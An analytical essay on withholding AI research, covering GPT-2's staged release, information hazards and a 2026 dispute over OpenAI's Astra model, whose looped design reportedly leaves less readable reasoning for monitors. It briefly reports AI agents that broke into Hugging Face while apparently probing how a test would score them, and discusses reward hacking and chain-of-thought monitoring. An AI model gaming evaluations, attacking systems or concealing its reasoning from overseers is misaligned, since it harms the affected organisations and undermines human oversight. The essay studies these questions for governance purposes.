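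His main reason was that people prepare badly for abilities they underestimate. A company that thinks its model is harmless will not pay to protect it from theft, and officials mostly react to what AI can already do. He thought a realistic improvement in understanding could cut the risk by tens of percent. He conceded that people who had underestimated AI might invest more once they knew better, and that good tests could help researchers make progress. But the keenest developers already know their models well, so test results mostly inform outsiders. He also thought a shortage of chips and trained staff limits these developers more than a lack of enthusiasm does.

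Christiano estimated the benefits of sharing at 5 to 10 times the costs, which he called a wild guess. If the benefits were a fifth of his estimate and the costs were double, the ratio would be between 0.5 and 1, and sharing would do net harm.

He also argued that speeding up the development of agents might do little harm because of an overhang, a stock of cheap improvements that developers haven't made yet and could later make all at once. In 2023 companies were spending billions of dollars on larger models. If they spent only millions on turning those models into agents, a little extra money could later produce a sudden jump in ability. Making the cheap improvements early speeds up progress now but slows it later, when the systems are more dangerous and a day of preparation is worth more.

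If each day of acceleration now gives back b days later, and a later day is worth w times as much as a day now, the trade is worthwhile when

b × w > 1.

Christiano guessed that b, the share of lost days regained later, was 0.5 for agents, though he considered anything from 0 to 0.9 reasonable. For technical safety research, he put w, the value of a later day relative to one today, at about 2, which only breaks even when b is 0.5. He expected w to be higher for policy. If w is 4, speeding up agents by 10 days now loses 10 days but gives back 5 later. Those 5 days are worth 20 of today's, so the net gain is equivalent to 10 of today's days.

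The argument can't justify speeding up AI in general. Christiano pointed out that b must average zero over all kinds of progress, because if everything happens a day earlier, no later slowdown makes up for that day. The argument supports speeding up only neglected kinds of work, where developers have left easy gains. He thought b was well below zero for making more and better chips, and he advised against deliberately speeding up the development of agents.

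### The replies

Christiano himself mentions the objection that progress has momentum. Better agents earn money, and the money buys chips and staff that speed up later progress. In that case b is negative, and at −0.3, speeding progress up by 10 days now speeds it up by another 3 days later. He replied that early spending makes further growth in spending harder, and that he had not seen anyone set out the opposite view properly. The boom since 2023 makes momentum look stronger than he allowed, since investors went on to find hundreds of billions of dollars. This evidence is not conclusive, because nobody can observe a world in which the boom began later.

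His premise about neglect is also out of date. Agents were a sideline in 2023, but by 2026 the leading companies were competing to build them and to use them in their own research. They have presumably made most of the easy gains, so b is probably lower now than his guess. That weakens the overhang argument but not his claim that officials need to know what the systems can do.

Christiano's other reason for worrying little about agents was that people could read their steps. He thought agents might become as useful as humans before showing any serious reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score by means its designers did not intend. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were apparently trying to find out how a test would score them. The attack shows that faster progress in agents is not as safe as he hoped. It doesn't refute his argument about the agents he had in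 mind, which people assemble from understandable parts, because companies have since relied heavily on reinforcement learning.

Sharing results may also intensify competition. Bostrom feared this effect, and in the race model, close rivals reduce their safety precautions when they learn each other's strength. The risk is smaller when the results are about a model already on sale. One reviewer of Christiano's essay concluded from it that testers should publish results while developers keep new training techniques private.

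Cottier's evidence is the hardest to reconcile with Christiano's view. Christiano thought the people driving progress would respond least to news about capabilities, but Cottier found that such news had been more valuable to DeepMind and Google than any technical detail. Both may be right about their own period. In 2020 the leading laboratories did not yet know how well large language models would repay their cost, and they learned this from GPT-3. By 2023 they already knew, so another impressive test score changed their plans much less.

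If publicising an insight speeds up progress, a critic or tracker should consider what the leading developers already believe. Most of them would learn little from a report that current agents can break into servers, though many legislators would learn a lot. But a report that an unfamiliar design works at full scale could speed up a rival's work in 2026, as GPT-3 sped up Google's in 2020.

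## Norms of withholding research

Publication restraint means delaying, trimming or withholding research because of the harm it might do. A developer can, for example, withhold a result that it expects would speed up rivals. Restraint protects the public only while everyone else with the same result also withholds it, so its supporters have tried to make it a norm for the whole field.

People who withhold research want to guard against information hazards, the risks of spreading true information, which Nick Bostrom classified in a 2011 paper. The information can be detailed data, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus, or only an idea, such as building the virus from its sequence. Bostrom also described attention hazards, in which someone points out the importance of a dangerous fact that is already public. For example, a critic creates an attention hazard by picking out the one promising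 design among a dozen published ones.

### How physicists stopped publishing on fission

Nuclear physicists tried to agree to withhold results in 1939, soon after German chemists reported that neutrons could split uranium. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, saw that a chain reaction, and perhaps a bomb, would be possible if each split released more than one new neutron. On 2 February he wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose team in Paris was looking for those neutrons, and suggested that physicists who found them should not publish the result.

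Joliot-Curie's team found that splitting uranium atoms release neutrons, and published in March 1939. Szilard and his colleagues had found the same thing, but asked the journal *Physical Review* to hold their papers. Enrico Fermi disliked the secrecy but accepted the majority's view, and British physicists were willing to withhold their papers too. Joliot-Curie refused by telegram in April. Related results were already public, and his team stood to lose the credit if anyone else published first. Szilard and his colleagues then published too. On 22 April, Joliot-Curie's team reported how many neutrons each split released, and two days later two chemists in Hamburg wrote to the German army about a possible new explosive.

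Efforts to withhold uranium research succeeded from the summer of 1940. By then Germany had invaded France, making it clear who might misuse the results, and two of Joliot-Curie's closest colleagues had fled to Britain. The Americans had also found a better method than asking each physicist to hold back results. In June the *Physical Review* printed the discovery of element 93, a step towards plutonium, and British scientists protested. Gregory Breit, an American physicist, persuaded journals to send uranium papers to a committee that could delay publication. The committee recorded when each paper arrived, so researchers could still show they were first. Military secrecy came later, with the Manhattan Project.

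Withholding fission research may soon have slowed the German nuclear program. In 1940 Szilard persuaded a reluctant Fermi to withhold a measurement showing that pure graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists tested impure graphite, got a discouraging result and turned to heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much this delayed them. Withholding research can also reveal that there is something to hide. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American fission papers had stopped appearing and inferred that the work had become secret.

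Breit's committee would be hard to copy in AI. Physicists needed journals to make their results known, but AI researchers post papers and code online without an editor's approval.

### The staged release of GPT-2

AI researchers had their first big public argument about restraint in 2019. On 14 February, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually coherent text. OpenAI feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and abuse, so it published a paper and a version with 124 million parameters but withheld the full version with 1.5 billion. It called this a staged release, in which a developer publishes a model in steps, starting with the weakest version, and watches the effects. Versions with 355 million and 774 million parameters followed in May and August.

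Fear of misuse was only part of the reason OpenAI withheld the model. For *Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane interviewed OpenAI staff, whom he identifies by pseudonyms. A senior member told him that the company also wanted to take a symbolic stand, because norms that did not start changing in 2019 would not be ready five years later, when they might matter much more. OpenAI also wanted to be first because it did not expect Google to be so careful. In January, Google had described writing long, realistic articles as an exciting use for a similar design.

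Academic language researchers mostly disapproved of OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching group fast.ai, reported in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) that they complained the model was nothing special and OpenAI was withholding it to create hype. The accusation of hype was easier to believe because OpenAI had briefed selected journalists in advance. The Next Web's *Who’s afraid of OpenAI’s big bad text generator* describes the resulting wave of reports about an AI too dangerous to release.

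The critics' better argument was about cost. Howard estimated that anyone could train such a model for about $100,000, including trial and error. A government planning a disinformation campaign could easily afford that, but many people who might build defences could not. He still valued the couple of months' warning that the delay gave everyone, and could not decide whether OpenAI was right. The online magazine The Gradient published an essay arguing that withholding the model was unnecessary for safety and bad for research. It also published a reply, *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, which objected to the common belief that access to AI is good in itself.

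Shevlane explains that caution easily looks like boasting, because a laboratory that withholds a model has to claim that it can do something new and dangerous, and claiming to have built something new also means claiming scientific credit. One researcher mocked OpenAI by tweeting that GPT-2 must be dangerous because it had beaten the previous best score on a test by 0.8 points. A sincerely cautious researcher therefore risks ridicule from the colleagues whose respect matters most.

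But OpenAI's stand also put pressure on other companies to hold back. Hugging Face trained its own version and promised not to release a bigger model until OpenAI did. AI21, an Israeli company, followed OpenAI's release schedule out of respect for colleagues, although it thought the danger was exaggerated. Nvidia published the code for an even larger model but withheld the weights, which an OpenAI employee attributed to fear of bad publicity. According to OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, by August the company had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and none had yet published a full-size copy.

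### Connor Leahy changes his mind

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, was one of the replicators. He spent about 200 hours on the project, using free computing from Google that he valued at roughly $43,000. In June 2019 he announced that he would publish his model on 1 July unless somebody convinced him not to. He distrusted authority and suspected OpenAI of hoarding information out of greed. He also told Shevlane that the mystery around GPT-2 had made copying it more attractive.

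OpenAI staff called Leahy within a day. They treated him respectfully and told him more about how governments might misuse such a model, but he still leaned towards publishing. He changed his mind after talking to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who conceded that GPT-2 itself would probably do little harm. Shlegeris argued that researchers needed a habit of caution before somebody built a dangerous system, and Leahy didn't want to become famous as the first person to break that habit. He later described the existing norm as "publish everything or we will make fun of you".

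Leahy's sacrifice was smaller than it first seemed, because he admitted in an *Addendum* that his model was much weaker than GPT-2. On one standard test its perplexity was 109, against 8.6 for OpenAI's. He still kept it private because he thought the faults were easy to fix and the model might save somebody else some computing power. *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, a forum post that reprints much of his explanation, praises him for inviting objections before acting. A commenter replied that the gesture was purely symbolic and he had listened partly because important people took him seriously. Both views could be true. The commenter's point about being taken seriously is useful to campaigners, since the same arguments delivered as insults might well have provoked him into publishing.

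Persuasion restrained Leahy only briefly. In 2020 he co-founded EleutherAI, a volunteer group that tried to reproduce GPT-3 and published the weights of the models it trained.

### What the delay achieved

In August 2019 two Brown University students, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a full-size copy of GPT-2 without consulting OpenAI's policy team. *OpenGPT-2*, which they wrote with colleagues, pointed out that OpenAI's strategy depended on such models being hard to replicate. The project used $500,000 worth of free computing, but Gokaslan told Shevlane that most of it was wasted and that a patient person could manage with less than $10,000. The software company Salesforce published a slightly larger model in September, and OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November.

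Google had hosted all of these replications, including Leahy's, on its cloud service, and had an interest in showing off its chips. After Leahy's project drew attention, Google asked the Brown students to release their model quietly. In this case, public concern led the company to advertise its help less, but not to stop helping.

Shevlane calls the staged release a partial success because it delayed public access to a comparable model by four to seven months. Companies complied more readily than universities, because their managers can block a paper and their lawyers and press officers worry about risk. A professor has much less power to stop a colleague from publishing.

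It's less clear that the delay prevented any harm. In November OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* reported no strong evidence of misuse. Readers in a Cornell study rated the full model's text only slightly more credible than text from the version public since August (6.91 against 6.72 out of 10), so withholding the full model for the last few months probably made little difference. By 2024 anyone could train a GPT-2-class model for around $20, according to *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024), though that price probably applies to the smallest version. Jack Clark, who had led OpenAI's policy team, compared the episode to investing, where a person can be right about what will happen but wrong about when.

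### When disclosure helps attackers more than defenders

Both sides of the GPT-2 dispute borrowed their arguments from computer security. Researchers who find a flaw in software usually warn its maker, wait a few weeks and then publish. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) explains why this practice works for software and why it may fail for AI.

A publication helps attackers only if they can use the knowledge and would not have obtained it anyway. The attackers who gain most are therefore in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. Publishing a scientific insight helps strong groups that had not thought of it, publishing code helps weaker programmers, and publishing trained weights helps those who can't pay for training.

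Publishing research helps defenders only if they don't already have the knowledge and are able to use it. Someone must also work on a defence, an effective defence must be possible, and people must be able to adopt it at a reasonable cost.

Suppose 100 people would like to misuse a discovery. Twenty would find it anyway, 50 could not use it even with the paper in front of them, and the other 30 are in the Goldilocks zone. Publication raises the number of capable attackers from 20 to 50. If it also leads to a defence that prevents a fraction f of the harm each one does, total harm falls only if

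50 × (1 − f) < 20,

so the defence must stop more than 60% of the harm. A software patch may stop nearly all of it. A public warning about fake voices might stop 20%, in which case publication doubles the harm.

| What researchers disclose | Available defence | How the defence spreads |
|---|---|---|
| A software flaw | Usually a complete fix within weeks | Automatic updates |
| A flaw in master-key locks, published in 2003 | Replacing the whole system | By hand, one building at a time |
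| A way to imitate voices | Detectors, which attackers can learn to evade | Monitoring calls, or teaching people to distrust familiar voices |
| How to enrich uranium, in the 1960s | Nothing adequate against the bomb | Not applicable |

People who misuse AI often exploit useful human habits, such as recognising the boss by his voice, and these habits are slow to change. Automatic detection is of limited help. OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95% of the full GPT-2's text. If it also wrongly flagged 5% of human writing, and one article in a hundred was machine-written, humans would have written about five in six of the articles it flagged.

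Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication does net harm to security in a significant fraction of AI cases. They offer a framework and examples but no measurements, leave out the general benefits of science, and deal mainly with deliberate misuse. But the framework suits capability research quite well if careless developers replace attackers. The Goldilocks zone then contains the companies that can afford a huge training run but have not had the idea, as was the case for DeepMind and Google before GPT-3. A better training method also does little to help anyone control the resulting model.

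### Proposals for the whole field

In *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (2019), Jess Whittlestone and Aviv Ovadya made some of the first detailed suggestions for withholding AI research. They argued that researchers can vary the content, timing and audience of a release, rather than only choosing between publishing and hiding their work. For example, they can publish an insight without the trained model, or give the model to vetted researchers first. They thought much of the disagreement about openness came from different beliefs about whether restraint works and how soon dangerous systems will arrive, which people can discuss more productively than openness as a principle.

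The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include companies, universities and civil society groups, added options for timing a release. A researcher can set a release date, set a date to reconsider, or wait for a particular event, such as another group coming close to the same result. A date helps outsiders because they can see whether the researcher keeps to it.

In March 2019 the Partnership on AI and OpenAI held a dinner at which AI researchers acted as a company's review board. *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?*, by Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley, reports a survey of 20 of them afterwards. Some wanted to keep full openness in almost all cases, some favoured review before publication, and some preferred sharing within trusted groups. They agreed that if the field restricted publication at all, everyone should follow the same rules. Many also thought it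 easier to avoid a dangerous project at the start than to finish it and then withhold it. That seems right, since researchers who have spent two years on a result have a strong reason to persuade themselves that it is harmless.

Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) made six recommendations. Researchers should report more about their work, including its likely consequences and the computing power it used, and should routinely discuss such consequences. Research managers should review risks earlier and praise staff who find them. Conferences should consider consequences in peer review and set up a separate process for risky papers.

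There is little evidence that the recommendations changed much. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, required a social impact statement in 2020 and announced a checklist in March 2021, both before the recommendations appeared. Its later checklists include a question about safeguards for releasing models with a high risk of misuse, which is closer to what the Partnership wanted. ICML, another large conference, has required impact statements since 2024, but authors who see nothing to highlight can comply by pasting in a standard sentence that it supplies. Conferences can also review only what researchers submit, and frontier AI companies submit less of their important work than they used to.

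### Ten groups and one mistake

A norm that most groups follow can still fail because of the unilateralist's curse, which Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described in a 2016 paper. When any one of many groups can take an action alone, a group that judges it too favourably tends to take it, even if all the groups mean well.

Suppose ten groups have the same dangerous result, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding that publication is safe. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one publishes is

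1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40.

If ten groups independently decide whether to publish a finding that should be withheld, and each has a 95% chance of correctly withholding it, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will publish. With 50 groups, the chance rises to about 92%.

Social pressure can help by making each group more hesitant. If the chance of a mistake falls from 5% to 1%, the chance that somebody publishes falls to about 10%. Consultation also helps, because if each group publishes only when at least one other agrees, the result gets out only when two or more make the same mistake, which happens about 9% of the time. The three philosophers similarly recommended that a group give weight to others in its position having chosen not to act. Leahy did this when he asked for objections first.

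The calculation assumes that groups make mistakes independently. Groups that read the same reassuring article may all make the same mistake, and consulting one another would then catch fewer errors. Vetoes, by contrast, lead to too much caution. If ten reviewers can each block a paper, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly condemning a beneficial one, they will block about 40% of the beneficial papers.

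Researchers often defend publishing by saying that somebody else will publish soon. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should disregard this and ask what policy they would want the whole field to follow. If ten groups each withhold their research only until they expect another group to publish, each can use the others as an excuse to publish. But a group that knows a rival's paper is coming out next week would achieve very little by withholding its own.

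### The case for keeping nearly everything private

In November 2018 MIRI went much further than case-by-case review and announced that its new research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning most results would stay inside the institute unless someone decided to release them. It wanted to avoid helping capability research and to let its researchers think freely, without first asking whether each new idea was safe to publish.

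Some people who work on AI safety think almost every idea about AI should be withheld. They think safety is harder than capability and has far fewer people working on it, so a published idea will usually help capability researchers more than safety researchers. They add that labelling an idea as dangerous doesn't help, because readers can tell from the label which ideas are powerful.

The decision to withhold a paper should depend on how much it would speed up safety research compared with capability research. If it brings safety research forward by 30 days and capability research by 10, safety gains 20 days, and if the numbers are reversed, it loses 20. The size of the two fields doesn't settle which outcome is more likely. A company with thousands of engineers already tries hundreds of ideas, so one more may speed it up by only an hour, while a small safety group may have nothing comparable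 and so gain more. Safety researchers also rarely know which of their untested ideas work at scale, so rivals would learn little from reading them.

The harm to safety research is easier to see. It is hard to work out how to control AI without discussing how it works, and people who are afraid to write about a subject may stop thinking about it. New researchers can't learn from withheld work, and outsiders can't replicate it or find its mistakes. For example, Leahy believed he had matched GPT-2, partly because he had mixed training data into his test data, until OpenAI helped him test his model.

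In December 2020, MIRI announced that the research it had kept private had largely failed. The research might have failed even if MIRI had published it, but other researchers could not study the failure closely, so some may have repeated it.

Sharing research only within a trusted circle keeps some of the benefit of criticism, but it gives someone the power to decide who is trustworthy. Researchers could request the largest version of Grover, a 2019 model that wrote fake news articles, by email, and were vetted with little more than a web search of their names. A stricter check would have been safer, but it would have favoured applicants from famous universities. A sensible compromise is to publish safety work by default and withhold the rare result that shows a new way of making models more capable, particularly if the researcher has tested it at scale.

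### What companies withhold now

By 2026 frontier companies withheld a great deal, but few followed the norms that safety researchers had proposed. OpenAI's March 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, training data and methods, citing both competition and safety. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist at the time, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason for the moment. In September 2024 the company released o1, a model that writes out its reasoning at length before answering, but hid this chain of thought, again listing competitive advantage among its reasons. DeepSeek soon released a comparable model, R1, and published an account of how it had trained it.

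Google DeepMind tightened its rules as well. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that the company was holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and that researchers had to convince several colleagues before they could publish. According to the newspaper's sources, the company had also stopped a paper that compared its Gemini model unfavourably with a rival. The six-month delay may slow the spread of dangerous methods, but suppressing an unfavourable comparison protects only the company.

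Companies can use internal review to block criticism as well as dangerous research. In 2020, Google's internal reviewers asked Timnit Gebru to hold back a paper on the risks of large language models. Google said the paper did not meet its standards, but many outsiders suspected censorship, and Gebru left the company during the dispute.

Anthropic comes closest to a policy of withholding research for safety. It wrote in 2023 that it generally did not publish research on making models more capable, to avoid speeding up AI progress. It has published a good deal of its safety research. But withholding capabilities research also keeps Anthropic's methods from competitors, so the company gives up little by doing it.

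### Telling restraint from commercial secrecy

The Partnership on AI foresaw that a company might protect its intellectual property "under the guise of social responsibility". Withholding a paper slows rivals equally whether the motive is profit or safety. But the motive matters when profit and safety conflict. A company that cares only about profit will hide an embarrassing test result, and will sell a dangerous model while keeping its design secret.

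Secrecy is poor evidence of motive, because some companies withhold research mainly for safety and others do so mainly for other reasons. Suppose an observer thinks that one in five secretive companies withholds research mainly for safety, and then learns that one of them has shown the withheld details to an outside auditor. If 60% of the safety-minded companies would do that and only 10% of the others would, the observer should now think there is a 60% chance that this company is safety-minded.

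Restraint is most convincing when the company gives something up. If Anthropic held back its Mythos models for months until it had better safeguards, as Amodei says, it gave up sales. A company that withholds a method but sells the resulting model at once gives up much less. Observers can also judge a company's restraint by what it publishes. A company that keeps its training methods private but releases its safety techniques, incidents and worst test results is withholding roughly what it should under the theory of information hazards. A company can't use that theory to justify publishing impressive scores while hiding its failures.

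Whittlestone and Ovadya wanted established procedures to govern these decisions, so that laboratories could not cite misuse as an excuse to keep advances to themselves. California's SB 53 provides a modest version of this. Developers may redact the safety documents they publish to protect trade secrets or public safety, but they must describe the kind of information they removed and the reason, as far as they safely can. They must also keep the full text for five years, so an investigator can later compare the stated reason with the removed passage.

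Until somebody makes that comparison, often only employees know whether a secret protects the public or the company. They have reason to keep quiet when their employer hunts for leaks, as OpenAI did in autumn 2026.

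## The Astra dispute: scrutiny against secrecy

The leak OpenAI was trying to trace concerned the design of Astra, which it released on 3 September 2026. Press reports claimed that the design made the model more efficient but its reasoning harder for people to check. Safety researchers thought outsiders needed to know this. OpenAI guards its model designs closely, and here it had a reason besides profit, because a rival that learned of the design might take it further and build a model that nobody could monitor.

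### Why a cheaper design can be harder to oversee

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose author helped write the forecast *AI 2027*, estimates that leading models have around 100 layers. Hard problems need more processing than one pass through the stack provides, so since late 2024 companies have had models write down intermediate results, read them back and go through the layers again. These notes are the model's chain of thought.

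The notes make a model more capable, and people can read them because they are mostly in ordinary language. They are an incomplete but useful record. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) reports that OpenAI has caught misbehaviour during training by monitoring the notes. Investigators also relied on them to work out what happened in the Hugging Face break-in.

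Recurrent depth is a design in which a model passes information repeatedly through the same layers before it writes anything. In an example from Astral Codex Ten, a four-layer model uses its second and third layers three times. Information passes through layers 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3 and 4, so the model does eight layers' worth of processing, but its developer has to build and store only four. The information in the loop is a list of thousands of numbers, which researchers can't yet read reliably.

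Suppose an ordinary model with 100 layers solves a problem by writing 1,000 words, with one pass through the layers per word. It uses 100,000 layer-steps. A looped version uses 200 layer-steps per word but needs only 400 words, so it uses 80,000. It costs 20% less to run, and people have 60% less text to check. But if the looped version needed more than 500 words, it would cost more than the ordinary one, so a company has a commercial reason to limit looping.

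### From private proposals to public alarm

In 2025 Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, who had not yet joined OpenAI, led a paper arguing that developers should preserve their ability to monitor chains of thought. Their co-authors included Jasmine Wang and leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. By summer 2026 some AI company staff were discussing efforts to build models that wrote down fewer of their reasoning steps. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the safety nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid building such models.

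Balesni, by then at OpenAI, posted a link to Greenblatt's draft in an internal channel that included the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by the Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal, which he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He says OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it and that he removed company secrets before sharing it. The proposal probably came too late to affect Astra, which OpenAI was already preparing to release.

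The private discussion became public on 1 September, when The Information published *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns*. It reported, citing an anonymous source, that Astra used recurrent depth and would reveal less of its reasoning. Greenblatt wrote that, if true, this "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said the company seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines. That line was informal, since the 2025 paper had asked developers to study how to preserve chains of thought but had not bound them to do so.

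Pachocki called the report "confused". He wrote that Astra's computational depth, meaning how much processing it does before it has to write something down, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He also worried about starting an industry-wide race to build models that nobody can monitor, as did his critics. In *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* (Kahn, 2026), several of them said Astra itself alarmed them less than the prospect that other companies might copy its design and take it much further.

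Pachocki's argument about depth is sound but limited. A model with 200 ordinary layers also does more processing between written words than a model with 100, and nobody had protested when companies added layers. Oversight depends on how much a model can do without writing, and doubling that amount still leaves it writing a great deal. But companies can add loops much more easily than layers, so a small first increase could lead to larger ones. OpenAI also acknowledged at the launch that its ability to monitor Astra had "decreased" compared with its previous model, according to Olson in *Altman's Opaque AI Is creating a new security dilemma*. The loops did not necessarily cause the decrease, since Pachocki expected monitoring to become harder for reasons unrelated to design.

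### The dismissals

Within weeks OpenAI began investigating the leak, and its security team asked Balesni, Korbak and Wang to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. They found that some of the three had exchanged disappearing messages with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. About a week later, around 1 October, OpenAI dismissed all three in simultaneous meetings.

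OpenAI says the three employees broke clear policies on handling sensitive information and that it did not dismiss them for raising safety concerns. In a statement reprinted by The Indian Express (2026), its research leaders described "a significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the three had made public. OpenAI later told NPR that each had violated policies more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with outside evaluators, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). A spokeswoman said that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

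The researchers say nobody gave them a written explanation. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and METR had hired Greenblatt to help read the logs. Korbak says managers told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni says managers told him he had spoken too much to outside safety groups.

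Wang, by contrast, says OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for opening an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access to the inbox for recruiting and ignored her request to remove that access, and she reported the mistake immediately. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the access itself was not the problem, so the public reason for Wang's dismissal is unclear.

Neither side has proved its case. All three researchers deny sharing confidential information with outsiders, and Greenblatt denies being The Information's source. OpenAI publicly accused the three of mishandling information but didn't say what it was. Nor has anyone shown that OpenAI dismissed them because of their views. They had argued for monitoring for months, with some support from executives, before the leak investigation began. Both accounts could be partly true, since a company may enforce a rule strictly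 against people it finds troublesome and overlook the same conduct in others. The messages that could have settled part of the dispute may no longer exist.

Wang has said that they were not the first employees to leave under suspicious circumstances. According to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*, OpenAI dismissed two other researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, in 2024. But companies with valuable secrets sometimes dismiss people they suspect of leaking, so these dismissals are weak evidence of retaliation.

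The dismissals could make other staff more cautious about talking to outsiders even if OpenAI was right. Korbak says former colleagues have told him that they are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise concerns. He has a stake in the dispute, but the fear he describes would be reasonable. The researchers say in their letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, which Financial Express quotes, that the company was still developing its policies during the Hugging Face investigation. An employee who does not know which conversations are allowed, and has just seen three colleagues lose their jobs over conversations, will probably talk to outsiders less.

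### What the publicity changed

OpenAI responded to the report with several assurances. Pachocki promised to share more about Astra's design later, and Altman wrote that the company was "sprinting on safety priorities". In October OpenAI agreed with the dismissed researchers that preserving people's ability to monitor models requires a commitment from the whole industry, including OpenAI. At the end of November OpenAI's leaders proposed monitoring as the first test a model should pass.

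None of these assurances delayed Astra, which OpenAI launched two days after the report. The company did say it had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning readable. If that limit reduced the model's performance, it was an act of caution, but OpenAI adopted it before the publicity. The limit may also have been the cheapest setting.

The report gave rivals little help with the method, because academics had already published research on looped models. On 9 September, the engineer and writer Raschka (2026) also published *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, a detailed guide to the idea and recent research on it. A competent laboratory could have found that research without his guide, but before September it had less reason to look.

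It was probably more useful to rivals to learn that looping worked well enough for a leading company to use it in its best model. They still learned less from this than Google had learned about size from GPT-3, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how much of Astra's ability comes from the loops. In response to a question from Astral Codex Ten, the AI model Fable estimated that doubling a model's depth by looping adds about 0.03 of a generation (a step like that from GPT-4 to GPT-5), compared with 0.25 for doubling the real layers. This is only a guess, but if it is roughly right, rivals gained little in ability from learning about the design, though they could still save money.

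OpenAI's defence also revealed roughly how far the company had taken looping, because Pachocki said Astra's depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Rivals deciding how much looping to test now had a reason to start small. Pachocki could hardly have reassured anyone without a similar disclosure, so a leak can force a company to choose between confirming a secret and looking reckless.

Olson's prediction that competitors will follow OpenAI isn't evidence that any has. Outsiders would have trouble telling, because the leading companies rarely describe their designs. Even if a rival announced a looped model, it might have begun the work before September. Pachocki had also promised to publish more details, so rivals may have learned from the report only what OpenAI would later have told them anyway. The size of the acceleration, if there was one, is therefore unknown.

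The White House accord was the companies' main joint agreement of that autumn. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists the steps that its six signatories agreed to in early December. The signatories are to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and, by 31 January 2027, have minimum standards for internal controls meant to ensure that models don't get into computer systems unexpectedly. None of the listed steps limits how opaque a model may be.

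### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator with nearly the same access as a company's staff could in principle examine a design like Astra's and tell the public whether people can still monitor the model, without describing the design.

METR had tried a looser arrangement in February and March 2026. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought. The newer arrangements put evaluators in the building:

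| Arrangement | People and time | What they can see | What they can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July–August | One researcher each, three weeks | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | A broad summary, without revealing what OpenAI redacted or that it did so |
| METR at Anthropic, from October | Six people | Tools like those of Anthropic's own risk assessors, with exceptions such as model architecture | Their own assessments; they can describe and dispute redactions |
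| Apollo Research at OpenAI, from November | Six people, four months | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and approved staff | Two reports; they can explain how redactions limit them |
| Transluce at OpenAI, from November | Six weeks on site | Selected models and OpenAI's alignment tests | Findings, except those about models that only OpenAI uses |

OpenAI controlled its summer pilot tightly. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that escorts accompanied the two researchers and that their OpenAI-issued devices never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. The researchers found weaknesses in the system. OpenAI said it had fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but the researchers had not checked the fixes. A company can therefore learn a lot from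 an evaluation that gives the public little means of judging the company.

Anthropic went further on 15 October, when it gave six METR researchers the level of access its employees have. It can't block METR's publications and can request redactions only in narrow categories, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Anthropic instead wants evaluators to see that material and publish reasoned conclusions.

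But Anthropic tells its staff not to share details of model architectures with METR, because it considers the risk of a leak high. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* says the permitted redactions cover "certain model architecture details". If Anthropic adopted recurrent depth, METR's team might not find out directly. They could still notice that the model wrote less when solving the same problems, or that its notes had become a less reliable guide to its behaviour. Those effects matter more for oversight than the design does, but a team that doesn't know the design may not know which tests to run.

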